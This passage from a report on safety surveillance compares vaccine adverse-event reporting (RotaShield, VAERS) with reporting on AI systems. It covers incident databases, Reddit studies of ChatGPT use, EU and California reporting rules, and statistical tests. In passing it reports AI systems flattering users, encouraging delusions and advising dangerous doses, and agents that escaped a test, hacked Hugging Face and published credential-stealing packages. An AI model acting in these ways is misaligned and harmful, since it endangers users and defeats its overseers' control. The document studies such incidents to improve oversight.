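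The timing was more suspicious, because twelve of the 15 infants fell ill within a week of a dose. Doctors may be quicker to report an illness that closely follows a vaccination, which would produce some clustering even with a harmless vaccine. But none of the twelve fell ill in the first two days, when a doctor would have been at least as likely to blame the vaccine.

CDC also had early figures from two other sources. At the health insurer Kaiser Permanente in Northern California, infants vaccinated in the previous week had 5.7 times the usual risk, but the confidence interval ran from 0.7 to 50. Minnesota had found 18 cases, five of them in vaccinated infants, all within two weeks of a dose. CDC called none of this conclusive, but on 16 July it recommended postponing the vaccine until November because the three sources agreed and more data would arrive within months. The rotavirus season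 was also four to six months away in most of the country, so a pause would have done little harm if the alarm proved false. Under the decision rule in the previous section, a fairly low probability that the risk was real was therefore enough to justify a pause.

The announcement brought in many more reports. By the end of the year, VAERS had 112 cases in infants who fell ill before mid-August. Zanardi, Haber and colleagues (2001), in *Intussusception among recipients of rotavirus vaccine*, confirmed 98, of which 60 had begun within a week of vaccination. They estimated that 7 to 16 of those 60 would have occurred by chance. Since vaccination had largely stopped, much of the jump from 15 to 112 must have come from people reporting earlier illnesses they hadn't reported. Publicity distorted the trend, as in the table above, but here it brought in real cases.

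CDC had meanwhile started two larger studies. For *Intussusception among infants given an oral rotavirus vaccine*, Murphy, Gargiullo and colleagues (2001) searched hospital records in 19 states and compared 429 infants who had intussusception with 1,763 healthy infants of the same age born at the same hospitals. The odds of intussusception were 21.7 times as high 3 to 14 days after a first dose (95% confidence interval 9.6 to 48.9). A separate analysis of only the affected infants compared the period after vaccination with other periods and gave a ratio of 29.4. The other study followed 463,277 children in managed care organizations, including 56,253 who had received the vaccine. CDC's *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception* reports that the risk 3 to 7 days after the first dose was 30 times as high in this study and 37 times as high in the 19-state study. Together,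 the two studies gave an estimate of one extra case for every 5,000 to 11,000 vaccinated infants.

The manufacturer withdrew RotaShield in October 1999. On 22 October the committee that advises CDC on vaccines withdrew its recommendation. CDC's *Withdrawal of Rotavirus Vaccine Recommendation* notes that the decision might not be right for other countries. Rotavirus killed 20 to 40 American children a year and about 600,000 worldwide, so the same risk of intussusception could be worth taking elsewhere.

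Neither confirmatory study was randomized, and observational studies have misled doctors before, for example about hormone therapy after menopause. But confounding is unlikely to explain these results, because it would have to multiply the risk at least twentyfold for a few days after a first dose and then disappear. According to CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception*, the risk rose only three- to sevenfold after the second dose, and did not rise after the third or once three weeks had passed.

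Unlike VAERS, these studies could also find cases that nobody had chosen to report. *Enhancing vaccine safety surveillance* (2001) linked the VAERS reports to the two studies to see whether combining them could reveal the reporting rate. For example, if hospital records show 100 cases and 50 of them also appear among the reports, the reporting rate is about 50%, provided that cases in the hospital records are no more likely than other cases to be reported.

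Manufacturers tested the next two rotavirus vaccines in trials with more than 60,000 infants, which was enough to detect a risk as large as RotaShield's, according to the Sentinel Initiative. Later monitoring was still necessary, because the trials found no significant increase in risk, while *Intussusception Risk after Rotavirus Vaccination in U.S. Infants* reports that studies after licensing found one for both vaccines.

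### Signals that nobody follows up

The RotaShield signal involved a suspected reaction and had the support of two federal agencies and two large studies. Most signals in medical journals have much less support. Loke and colleagues searched for disproportionality analyses from 2017 to 2021 that claimed to have found new reactions, and collected 56 such signals for 24 drugs. They then looked for later studies that had tested these signals, and found none that confirmed any of them. Other papers had still cited the original analyses a median of seven times, and the esketamine paper 61 times.

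Some of the 56 may still be true, and there was some relevant evidence. One later study, for example, found no link between certain antiviral drugs and problems at birth, which counts against a signal for miscarriage. Regulators and companies may also have investigated some signals without publishing the results, but a pharmacist who comes across one of these papers can't know whether they did.

Individual case reports fare only a little better. In earlier work, Loke and others followed up 63 published reports of suspected reactions. Almost six years after publication, 52 of them had not been evaluated in detail, and controlled studies had supported only three.

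Loke and colleagues describe two attempts to check disproportionality analysis against other evidence, which reached different conclusions. One started from a random selection of drugs and compared reporting odds ratios with Cochrane reviews, which are systematic reviews of medical studies, mostly trials. It found a weak correlation for 125 adverse effects of six drugs. The other compared results for 15 drug-event pairs with observational studies and found a significant correlation.

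The difference probably comes from how the researchers chose the pairs. All 15 were established reactions that had led European regulators to act. The comparison could show that larger risks tend to go with larger ratios when a drug causes the event, but not how often a high ratio is a false alarm, because it contained no false alarms. An analyst with a new signal doesn't yet know whether it is real, so the random selection is closer to that situation. But trials often measure harms poorly, as Qureshi and colleagues found, so some of the disagreement may be due to flaws in the reviews.

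### The case for a screening tool

Ahmadi, Chalabianloo and Muanda (2025) argue in *Reply* that critics expect the wrong thing of signal detection. They are answering a letter about their own analysis, which had linked a common antibiotic to severe respiratory failure in young people. They say signal detection is only the first step, before validation, clinical review, prioritization and a regulatory decision. False positives are expected at that stage, and a signal should not be read as a finding about cause. They credit the FDA's database with helping to identify several real dangers or support the evidence for them, including the heart risks of the painkiller rofecoxib.

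This is a good defense of the method, since a screening test that never gave a false alarm would miss many real reactions, but it is less convincing as a description of the literature. Loke and colleagues cite a review team that judged that 40 of 100 published analyses used causal language in the abstract or conclusion. Even if signals were never meant to show causation, a large minority of the people publishing them write as if they do. Ahmadi and colleagues also say that good analyses often lead to regulatory action and new warning labels. That fits their account only if somebody carries out the steps between the analysis and the action, and there is no sign that anyone did so for the 56 published signals.

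Better reporting might help. Hammad and colleagues cite a review of 100 analyses in which 78% lacked clear definitions of the cases, reactions or comparison drugs, and 32% didn't say what ratio would count as a signal. When an analysis doesn't state its threshold, readers can't tell whether the analyst chose one after seeing the results. Experts from universities, industry and regulators have since produced READUS-PV, a checklist of what such papers should report.

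Hammad and colleagues welcome the checklist but doubt that it will solve much, because a fully reported analysis can still be biased. They also note that its effect on false alarms is speculative. They propose that regulators lead a consortium to set standards for which signals researchers should publish and when. All of them work for the drug company Takeda, which has an interest in fewer public alarms about drugs, but their example of statins is fair. An early analysis linked these cholesterol drugs to the nerve disease ALS, and neither an FDA investigation nor later studies found an increased risk.

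### Where the analogy with AI breaks

An infant vaccinated in December 1998 and one vaccinated in June 1999 received the same product, so CDC could add their cases together. But a company can change an AI model at any time without changing its name, as OpenAI did with the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025.

VAERS took more than five months to collect its first ten reports on RotaShield. If a company updated its assistant every month, ten reports over that period would come to about two per version, fewer than the three that analysts of drug reports commonly require before they calculate a ratio. Pooling the versions would give enough reports, but the harmless versions would dilute the signal from a harmful one. Even users of the same version may get different behavior, because the assistant's answers depend on the conversation, stored memories and the app developer's instructions.

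A vaccination also has a known date, which made it possible to see the cluster of cases between the third and seventh days. Someone who talks to a chatbot every evening for a year has no comparable date from which to count. CDC attributes the success of the RotaShield investigation to a distinctive illness that came soon after the dose, at a rate of about one case per 10,000, and it considers disorders with a slow or delayed onset much harder to investigate. When a chatbot invents a drug dose that puts a patient in hospital the same night, the harm resembles the RotaShield illness, while growing emotional dependence on a chatbot resembles the slower disorders.

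Disproportionality analysis would also be harder to apply to AI systems. Drug databases cover thousands of products, so "all other drugs" is a fairly stable baseline. If one assistant accounted for most of the reports in an AI database, a problem with it could hide the same problem in every smaller product, as the 500 extra reports of pancreatitis do in the table.

Reports about AI are easier to check in one respect, because a developer can put the same question to the same model a thousand times, while an infant can receive a first dose of a vaccine only once. Repeating the question this way works only if the report records which version the person was using and the developer has kept that version.

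## What reports about AI systems have revealed

AI has no equivalent of VAERS. Dai and colleagues (2026) know of no widely used system that collects the public's reports about one AI product and analyzes them together. Reports about AI are instead scattered across news archives, company inboxes, social media posts and legal filings. They have revealed problems and uses that nobody had planned to look for, but they show very little about how common these are.

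### Where the reports come from

Two public collections of AI incidents rely mostly on the news. Anyone can submit a case to the AI Incident Database, and its editors decide whether to accept it. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs an AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor that scans headlines worldwide. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the two collections' definitions of an incident. The database includes alleged harms and near harms, while the OECD's definition requires that harm occurred. If a chatbot recommends a fatal dose and a nurse catches the mistake, the event fits the database's definition but not the OECD's. Wei and Heim found that no consensus definition had emerged by July 2025.

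Both collections reflect journalists' interests. For instance, Incident 1075 in the AI Incident Database concerns New Orleans police who used banned facial-recognition software. Dai and colleagues point out that the harm came from the police's use of the software, not from a particular failure of it. The entry can't be used to estimate how often the software misidentifies people.

Developers probably hold far more reports than either collection, in the form of complaints and bug reports, but they rarely share them. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026), McGregor, the founder of the AI Incident Database, recalls hoping that companies and governments would contribute their own records, but eight years later few do. He attributes much of this to liability, since a company that writes down exactly how its product hurt someone may have to give the document to the lawyers suing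 it. Automated monitoring can't fully replace complaints. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not monitoring software, reported 38.3% of incidents.

Social media posts are public and appear quickly, and complaints there helped bring about the GPT-4o rollback of April 2025. But some of the posts about that update came from users who were trying to provoke a dangerous answer. These posts show what the model could do, which may differ greatly from what most users saw.

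| Source | How a case gets in | What is likely to be missing |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Somebody submits it and an editor accepts it | Harms that never reach the news |
| OECD monitor | Software finds it in news coverage | Harms that never reach the news |
| Complaints to developers | A user notices a problem and writes in | Mistakes that users can't spot; for outsiders, nearly everything |
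| Social media | A user thinks it worth posting | Dull, private or embarrassing problems |
| Reports required by law | A company decides that the event meets the legal threshold | Minor harms and most near misses |

### Why a rising count doesn't show rising risk

Totals vary by source, and the sources have no shared rule for what counts as one incident. Shaffer Shane, in *AI incident reporting*, gave an early figure of more than 10,000 safety incidents that news outlets had recorded since 2014. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, writes that the OECD monitor has documented thousands of harms. The numbering of the New Orleans case suggests that the AI Incident Database has over a thousand entries.

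As with the eighty complaints in the invented case, these totals could double because of more use or more reporting as well as more failures. Small changes in how a collection works can also affect its total. The AI Incident Database ranks its contributors on a leaderboard to encourage submissions, which could raise the count without any change in AI systems' behavior. A count can also fall while harm grows, because journalists lose interest in familiar kinds of failure.

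Dividing the number of reports by the amount of use works for self-driving cars, whose operators record the miles they drive, but few other areas have a comparable measure of use. Santoro cites an estimate that 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applicants. That estimate doesn't measure how many hiring decisions AI influenced, and employers don't have to disclose that number.

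In healthcare, it isn't clear what to count. Santoro suggests three candidates: every output an AI system produces, every decision in which a clinician responds to its recommendation, and every patient encounter in which a system is active. The choice can change which of two hospitals looks safer. If AI errors harm ten patients at each, the hospital whose system produces more outputs but is active in fewer encounters has the lower rate of harm per output and the higher rate per encounter.

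| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients harmed | 10 | 10 |
| AI outputs | 2,000,000 | 500,000 |
| AI-assisted decisions | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| Patient encounters involving AI | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Harms per million outputs | 5 | 20 |
| Harms per 10,000 decisions | 5 | 2.5 |
| Harms per 10,000 encounters | 10 | 10 |

Hospital A looks four times as safe as Hospital B, half as safe, or equally safe, depending on the denominator. Hospital A's software may simply recalculate every patient's risk score more often, which adds outputs that nobody reads. Decisions are probably the best denominator for judging how far clinicians can rely on the AI's advice, but most electronic health records don't mark which decisions involved AI. Santoro notes that only a comparison with care that didn't use AI could show that AI caused the harm.

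### Collecting reports about one system

Dai and colleagues propose a different kind of collection, which they call aggregated individual reporting. People affected by a particular AI system report specific experiences with it. An administrator combines the reports over time to describe how the system behaves, and acts on certain results. In the invented case of the health assistant, users and their families would report bad advice, and the company would group the reports by type. If it found a cluster of dangerous doses after an update, it might restore the old model.

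The administrator can be the developer, an organization that uses the product, or an outsider such as a government agency or charity. A developer knows when it changed the product and can fix it, but can also ignore the results. A hospital that buys an AI product can't change the software, but it can change its own rules and press the vendor for improvements. Outsiders have neither the logs nor control of the product, so they must rely on publicity or the courts. They also tend to run out of money. Dai and colleagues mention UberCheats, a now-defunct browser extension for checking Uber workers' pay.

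Aggregated reporting collects many reports about one AI system, which together can build up a picture of its faults. An incident archive covers many systems, so counting its entries mainly shows how often different kinds of event made the news. In flaw disclosure, a researcher or user tells a developer about a fault, sometimes for a reward, and the process usually ends when the developer has dealt with that report. Aggregating similar reports may reveal a problem that no single report would.

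The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint to the bank concerned, which has to respond, but it does not aggregate the complaints. Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or legislation that came from patterns in them, although academics who analyzed them together found troubling trends. By contrast, Mozilla aggregated reports of YouTube videos that people regretted watching, which it collected through a browser extension. It found that YouTube's recommendations were responsible for a disproportionate share of these videos, and that people outside the English-speaking world were affected most. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it changed its algorithm.

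Gailmard and colleagues focus on who should have to report. They reviewed 21 studies of American reporting systems and identified five design features: which events to report, how to keep revising the rules, what penalties and legal protections to offer, which reports to make mandatory, and who can see the data. They would require developers to report only narrowly defined, severe events, at least at first, because they argue that broad requirements overwhelm an agency with trivial reports. Anyone could report lesser harms voluntarily. They would also send reports about AI in medicine or aviation to the existing reporting systems for those fields.

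Legal protection could ease the problem that McGregor describes. Pilots who report to the US Aviation Safety Reporting System are shielded from civil liability and license suspension. A narrow list of events that must be reported can include only the dangers its writers have thought of, and few people would have put flattery on such a list before April 2025. Voluntary reports would have to reveal such unforeseen dangers, and somebody would have to analyze those reports together, as Dai and colleagues propose.

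### Clinicians' feedback on an AI scribe

Dai and colleagues also describe an earlier study that two of them helped carry out, *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025). A hospital system used an AI product that listens to appointments and drafts the clinical notes. Clinicians could describe its mistakes in their own words, and the data also included the drafts and their edit history. The researchers clustered recent feedback and found types of error that could endanger patients, such as mistakes about medications that have to be taken on a schedule.

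Clinicians are well placed to catch these errors because they were in the room. A fluent note with the wrong schedule might look sensible to anyone who read only the note. But clinicians differed in how they gave feedback, and the researchers didn't correct for this. A tired doctor may also sign a faulty note without reading it closely. The feedback therefore can't show how often the scribe makes mistakes, or whether its notes are worse in one department than in another.

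The edit history could fill part of this gap, since it would include corrections that clinicians made without comment. It would also include style changes and miss errors that nobody noticed. But the hospital doesn't need an error rate to warn clinicians about medication schedules and tell the vendor. Both steps take little effort, so fairly weak evidence is enough to justify them.

### Three years of posts about ChatGPT

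*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) examined 137,154 posts by 89,346 users on Reddit's main ChatGPT forum, written from December 2022 to November 2025. It left out very short posts and those with fewer than two comments. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a type of neural network that can pick out recurring themes, and found 128. They dropped 42 that were generic, rare or off topic, and had a language model label each post for the other 86.

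Many of the results are unsurprising. Requests for basic help and speculation about the future of AI both became less common. But posts about using ChatGPT for emotional support or therapy rose from 0.7% of all posts in January 2023 to 3.0% in November 2025, and posts about feeling attached to it rose from 0.6% to a peak of 3.8% in April 2025. These were mostly different people with different concerns. There were 2,253 posts about therapy and 2,926 about attachment, but only 364 were about both.

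The researchers dated the changes by fitting a line to each theme's share of posts over time and letting it bend only on the dates of twelve major product releases. They repeated this on 100 random resamples of the posts and kept the bends that appeared in at least half. Both themes began to rise more steeply on 13 May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o.

Complaints alone might not have revealed this trend, because people who are happy with a chatbot have little reason to file a report, even if regulators or psychologists would want to know how they use it. Of the posts about therapy but not attachment, 20% contained a personal story about ChatGPT's positive impact, compared with 1.8% of all posts.

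The researchers then asked whether anyone could have seen the trend at the time. They went through the posts in date order and tested whether the share on therapy had grown by more than 5% from its earlier level, setting the chance of ever raising a false alarm at 10%. The earliest alert came on 29 October 2024, about six months before the GPT-4o rollback drew wide attention to how the model treated its users.

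That date is a best case, because the researchers already knew which theme mattered. Posts expressing gratitude to ChatGPT would have set off an alert at about the same time, and an analyst in 2024 might not have known how to interpret either alert. The result also depended on how well the software had learned the theme. When the researchers used the version of the theme it had learned from the first 16 weeks of posts, the software raised no alert.

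The subject was already known in October 2024. The paper's appendix cites a *Washington Post* article on AI therapy from four days before the alert, and notes that OpenAI's safety document for GPT-4o, published that August, discussed emotional reliance on the model. But most press coverage relied on personal stories, while the forum data could show that this kind of use was growing.

Dai and colleagues don't claim that GPT-4o caused the growth. OpenAI had introduced a memory feature in April 2024 and released a more advanced voice mode in July, and either could have made ChatGPT feel more like a companion. The fitted line could bend only on release dates, so a change with some other cause would also have appeared at the nearest release. A formal causal analysis would need stronger assumptions, which the researchers chose not to make.

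They also decline to estimate how many people use ChatGPT this way. Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, white and educated, and people post about what they find new or moving. A topic's share can grow because other topics fade, but this is unlikely to explain the whole rise in therapy posts. More than three-quarters of all other posts would have had to disappear for that alone to raise the share from 0.7% to 3.0%.

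OpenAI researchers reported in September 2025 that only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages concerned companionship or social and emotional issues. Yet in the week after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o that August, emotional engagement featured in at least 406 of the 1,332 complaints on the forum (30.5%). Dai and colleagues take the difference as some evidence of how much this use matters to people. It may also mean that people who lose a companion are much more likely to post about it than people who lose a spreadsheet assistant. Both explanations are plausible, and the posts don't contain enough information to distinguish them.

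### Early accounts of delusions

In spring 2025, people on Reddit began describing severe mental health crises in which ChatGPT seemed to have encouraged "spiritual delusions". *Rolling Stone* covered these accounts in May, and *The New York Times* described similar cases in June. Dai, Garcia and colleagues could find no press report earlier than the *Rolling Stone* article.

These accounts were good reason to investigate. They described a serious harm that seemed to develop over many conversations, so standard tests of a model's answers could easily miss it. The sycophantic GPT-4o update of late April may have made some of the crises worse, but it can't have started them all. Dai and colleagues note that many had already been going on for weeks by then.

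The accounts couldn't show how common the problem was, or whether ChatGPT caused it. If one adult in 5,000 develops delusions for the first time each year for reasons unrelated to AI, that would be 100,000 people a year among 500 million users, or about 1,900 a week. Many of them would talk to a chatbot about their new beliefs, so journalists would find plenty of disturbing stories even if the chatbot were harmless. In the RotaShield investigation, CDC could compare the reports with a known rate of intussusception. The same kind of comparison here would require the rate of new delusions among similar people who don't use chatbots.

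Heavy use of ChatGPT could also be an early symptom of mania rather than a cause, since someone who is becoming manic may sleep less and spend the night talking to it. If a transcript shows that the chatbot told a user he was a prophet, that is a fault in the model whatever its consequences, but the transcript can't show whether he would have become ill anyway.

Later researchers have studied the conversations themselves rather than secondhand accounts. Dai and colleagues cite two studies from 2026 that used transcripts donated by users. Chowdhury and Garimella found that emotional engagement with ChatGPT was growing, as it was on Reddit. Moore and colleagues studied delusional spirals. Donated transcripts let researchers see how a chatbot responded as a user's beliefs changed, but people choose whether to donate, so the transcripts don't give a rate either.

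Public concern about chatbots' psychological effects grew. Among Reddit posts that used the word "bot" or "chatbot", the share about these effects rose from 1% in January 2023 to 24% in November 2025. Some of the increase must reflect the news coverage, so it is poor evidence that delusions became more common.

### What companies have to report

The EU AI Act creates two reporting duties. Article 73 covers AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, while Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models. Both apply to a "serious incident", which is one that "directly or indirectly leads to" death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Under Article 73, a company must report once it has established that a causal link between its system and the incident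 exists or is reasonably likely. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the deadline is two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for most other incidents.

In April 2026, Santoro expected the EU's reporting rules to take effect that August. An amendment that came into force in July postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Article 73 is therefore unlikely to produce much data before those dates. The reporting duty for general-purpose models already applies.

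"Reasonably likely" is a much lower standard than proof, but the company must still judge the cause before it reports, whereas people can report to VAERS without doing so. If Article 73 had covered chatbots in early 2025, a company that had never heard of chatbot-linked delusions could have judged the link unlikely and reported nothing.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires more harm before a company has to report. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) and loss of control of a model count only if they lead to death or injury. A third category covers catastrophes that kill or seriously injure 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if this shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". New York has adopted the same definition of a reportable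 incident.

Some examples show how far these rules determine what ends up in the data:

| Event | Reportable in the EU? | Reportable in California? |
|---|---|---|
| A user dies after following a chatbot's advice on a dose | Yes, if the advice led to the death | No |
| Someone steals a leading model's weights, and nobody is hurt | Yes, in the European Commission's view | No |
| AI agents escape a test and hack another company, and nobody is hurt | Probably, but the wording is disputed | Generally not |
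| A chatbot recommends a fatal dose, but a nurse notices | Probably not | No |

The third row describes the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* explains why it was uncertain how the Act applied. The Act's definition of a serious incident was written for AI systems, and "property" in that context seems to mean physical objects. The European Commission reads the duty for general-purpose models as including serious cybersecurity breaches, but its guidelines don't bind companies or courts. OpenAI notified the EU of the break-in but did not report an earlier incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. An analyst with only the EU's reports would have counted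 one of the two incidents.

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, criticizes both California's and the EU's rules. California officials said that the Hugging Face incident fell below the state's threshold. The EU received a report, but its rules don't require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn with the rest of the industry. GovAI also observes that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, AI companies' own disclosures and the companies the agents had attacked, rather than through mandatory reporting.

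GovAI wants the rules to cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use. It would require independent investigations of the most serious cases and specify which data developers must keep. It also proposes trying out legal protection for companies that report early and candidly. These rules would cover more than the short list of severe events that Gailmard and colleagues would start with, and could produce the flood of minor reports they fear.

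LawAI suggests that California limit that risk by requiring companies to report certain observable events, such as a model getting around its developer's controls or carrying out a cyberattack by itself, whether or not they cause harm. Two companies should then report the same event in the same way, which they may not do if each has to judge whether catastrophic risk has "materially" increased. LawAI would also keep a broader category for near misses and other events that the developer considers important.

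California's government is already working on proposals to amend the law, including a definition that would cover incidents like the Hugging Face breach. If the legislature adopts such a definition, the number of reported incidents will probably jump, even if incidents become no more common. Analysts should therefore compare only events that were reportable under both versions of the law.

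## Testing hypotheses on the reports themselves

An analyst can test a hypothesis on reports if they chose the hypothesis before looking at the reports and can limit how far reporting habits distort the data. Dai and colleagues (2025) express this condition as a formula. They first check whether any group of users files more than its share of reports, then work out how much of the excess could be due to that group being more willing to report.

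### A test that runs as reports arrive

Suppose parents of small children make up 20% of the health assistant's users. If they receive unsafe advice as often as other users and are as likely to complain about it, they should file about 20% of the complaints. The null hypothesis, which the test tries to refute, is that the group's share of complaints is at most β times its share of users, where β is a factor the analyst chooses. With β = 1.75, the null hypothesis is that parents file at most 35% of complaints.

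The company wants the answer as soon as the evidence is strong enough, because people keep using the assistant. But an ordinary test with a 5% threshold is designed for a single analysis of the data. An analyst who repeats it after every complaint will eventually get a false alarm.

One of the tests that Dai and colleagues use avoids this by treating evidence as winnings in a betting game. The analyst starts with $1 and bets against the null hypothesis before each complaint arrives. The money is multiplied by 1.65 if the complaint comes from a parent and by 0.65 if it comes from anyone else. If parents file exactly 35% of complaints, the average multiplier is 0.35 × 1.65 + 0.65 × 0.65 = 1, so the analyst can't expect to gain. If parents file fewer, the analyst can expect to lose. In either case, by Ville's inequality, the chance that the money ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20, however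 long the game lasts. The analyst can therefore check the total after every complaint and raise an alarm if it reaches $20, with at most a 5% risk of a false alarm.

In general, the multiplier is 1 + λ(*x* − βμ₀), where *x* is 1 if the report comes from the group and 0 otherwise, μ₀ is the group's share of users, and λ is the size of the bet, between 0 and 1. The example uses λ = 1. Dai and colleagues adjust λ after each report so that the money grows quickly when the null hypothesis is false.

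To test many groups, the analyst plays a separate game for each and multiplies the target by the number of groups. For 20 groups the target is $400, which keeps the risk of any false alarm at 5%. The groups can overlap, but the analyst has to list them beforehand. Because winnings compound, reaching $400 takes only about twice as many complaints as reaching $20. If parents really file half the complaints, an analyst who makes the best fixed bet needs roughly 127 complaints instead of 64.

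### From a share of reports to a risk

Parents may file more than their share because they receive more unsafe advice or because they complain more readily. The report-to-incidence ratio, or reports per harmful event, separates the two. By Bayes' rule, a group's share of reports divided by its share of users equals its members' probability of reporting divided by the average user's. Each of those probabilities is the risk of harm times the report-to-incidence ratio, so:

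share of reports ÷ share of users = (group's risk ÷ average risk) × (group's report-to-incidence ratio ÷ average ratio)

If the test shows that the left side is at least β, and the analyst assumes that the last factor is at most *b*, then the group's relative risk (its risk divided by the average) is at least β/*b*. With β = 1.75 and *b* = 1.25, the relative risk is at least 1.4, so parents receive unsafe advice at least 40% more often than the average user.

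Suppose newspapers report that a chatbot recommended a dangerous dose for a toddler, and parents start to file three times as many complaints per unsafe answer as the average user. With *b* = 3, the bound falls to about 0.58. Parents could then be receiving unsafe advice 42% less often than average and still set off the alarm, so the alarm doesn't establish that their risk is above average. The analyst would need β = 4.2 to restore the bound to 1.4, and parents would have to file 84% of all complaints to reach that value.

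To estimate *b*, the analyst needs an outside source, such as the hospital records that researchers linked to VAERS reports after the RotaShield withdrawal. Even without one, the analyst can use the formula to work out how large *b* would have to be for the conclusion to fail. In the original example, if *b* is 1.5, the relative risk is at least 1.17, which is still above average. The conclusion fails only if *b* could be 1.75 or more.

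The method also can't detect a harm that affects all users equally. If the March update doubled the rate of unsafe advice for everyone, parents would still file 20% of the complaints. If two versions of the assistant were in use at once, an analyst could compare them by treating the users of each as a group, but users of the new version might differ from the others in ways that affect their risk.

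### Vaccine reports and mortgage denials

Dai and colleagues tried the method on VAERS reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They defined 29 groups by age and sex and estimated each group's share of vaccinated people from government data. They then went through the reports in the order VAERS received them, with β = 2 and a 10% limit on the risk of any false alarm. The betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports, and boys aged 12 to 17 on 8 May, after 241.

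They compared this with two versions of a Z-test, which raises an alarm when a group's count of reports exceeds its allowed share by a wide enough margin. One version, which strictly limits false alarms no matter how many reports have come in, flagged the young men after 69 reports. The other flagged them after only 34, but it relies on a large-sample approximation that makes its limit on false alarms approximate, so the researchers didn't let it raise an alarm before the 25th report.

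The test might have saved time, because the published studies that identified young men as the worst-affected group came later. But someone had to think of myocarditis before running it, and Dai and colleagues suggest that case reports from early 2021 could have prompted the search. An agency prompted by those reports would have had to leave those patients out of the test, and would probably have raised the alarm later than these dates.

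The alarm also wouldn't have shown that the vaccine caused the myocarditis. Young men develop myocarditis more often than most people anyway, so they could file more than their share of reports even after a harmless vaccine. As with RotaShield, the agency would have needed to know how many cases to expect without the vaccine.

Nobody had collected reports about mortgage decisions, so the researchers simulated them. They used records of 183,000 applicants whom three large American lenders had turned down in 2019, and divided them into 115 groups by race, sex and age. An applicant counted as harmed if they were turned down despite a healthy ratio of debt to income. An earlier investigation by the news site *The Markup* had found racial disparities in the same records. Because the records covered everyone, the researchers could check whether the groups each test flagged had really suffered more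 harm.

They tried three assumptions about who would complain. The table shows the average number of reports before the first alarm with β = 1.2, with the flagged group's true relative risk in brackets.

| Who complains | Approximate Z-test | Strict Z-test | Betting test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly applicants with healthy finances | 85 (1.62) | 2,002 (1.67) | 638 (1.70) |
| Everyone who is turned down | 69 (1.59) | 1,546 (1.60) | 519 (1.65) |
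| Mostly applicants in financial trouble | 60 (1.50) | 1,065 (1.53) | 403 (1.65) |

The betting test needed less than half as many reports as the strict Z-test, with the same guarantee. The approximate Z-test was much faster but less reliable. In one setting, where β = 1.6 and most complaints came from applicants in financial trouble, the groups it flagged first had an average relative risk of only 1.05.

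The flagged groups in the table had suffered far more harm than the formula guaranteed. In the simulations, the group that over-reported most had a report-to-incidence ratio between 1.4 and 2.7 times the average, depending on who complained. With β = 1.2, the lower bound on a flagged group's rate of harm is therefore between 0.44 and 0.86 times the average, which is too low to show that the group was harmed more than average. The bound assumes the worst case, in which the flagged group is also the one that over-reports most. That case didn't arise here, but an analyst who had only the complaints wouldn't know that.

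A higher β gives a stronger guarantee but requires many more reports. When mostly applicants with healthy finances complained, raising β from 1.2 to 1.8 increased the average number of reports the betting test needed from 638 to more than 16,000. By comparison, the health assistant in the invented case received eighty complaints in its worst month.

In both experiments, the researchers chose data with a disparity that others had already found. This was a sensible way to check the method, but it doesn't show that the method would discover an unknown disparity. The mortgage result also compares groups of applicants with each other, so it doesn't show how many of them a different lender, or a different way of deciding, would have approved.

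### Robotaxi crashes per mile

Unlike the complaints, robotaxi crashes can be counted per mile driven and compared with the crash rate of human drivers, which shows what happens without the system. Since 2021, an order from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes of their automated vehicles. At first the order covered any physical contact. Since 16 June 2025 its thresholds have been closer to those for reporting an ordinary crash to the police, so totals from before and after that date aren't comparable.

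The order doesn't require companies to report mileage, and Waymo is the only operator that publishes enough mileage data for a comparison.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compares Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same urban areas and years. The study is from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which is funded by American car insurers. Waymo publishes its own comparison, which now runs to June 2026. Both exclude freeways. The table gives crashes per million miles. The intervals in the last three rows are approximate because they are based on Waymo's crash counts and treat the human rate as exact.

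| Waymo miles | Crashes counted | Waymo | Human drivers | Waymo's rate is lower by (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million, to December 2024 | Serious enough to report to the police | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% (60–75%) |
| 50 million, to December 2024 | Nonfatal injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% (68–89%) |
| 271 million, to June 2026 | Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% (79–85%) |
| 271 million, to June 2026 | An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% (77–85%) |
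| 271 million, to June 2026 | Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% (85–99%) |

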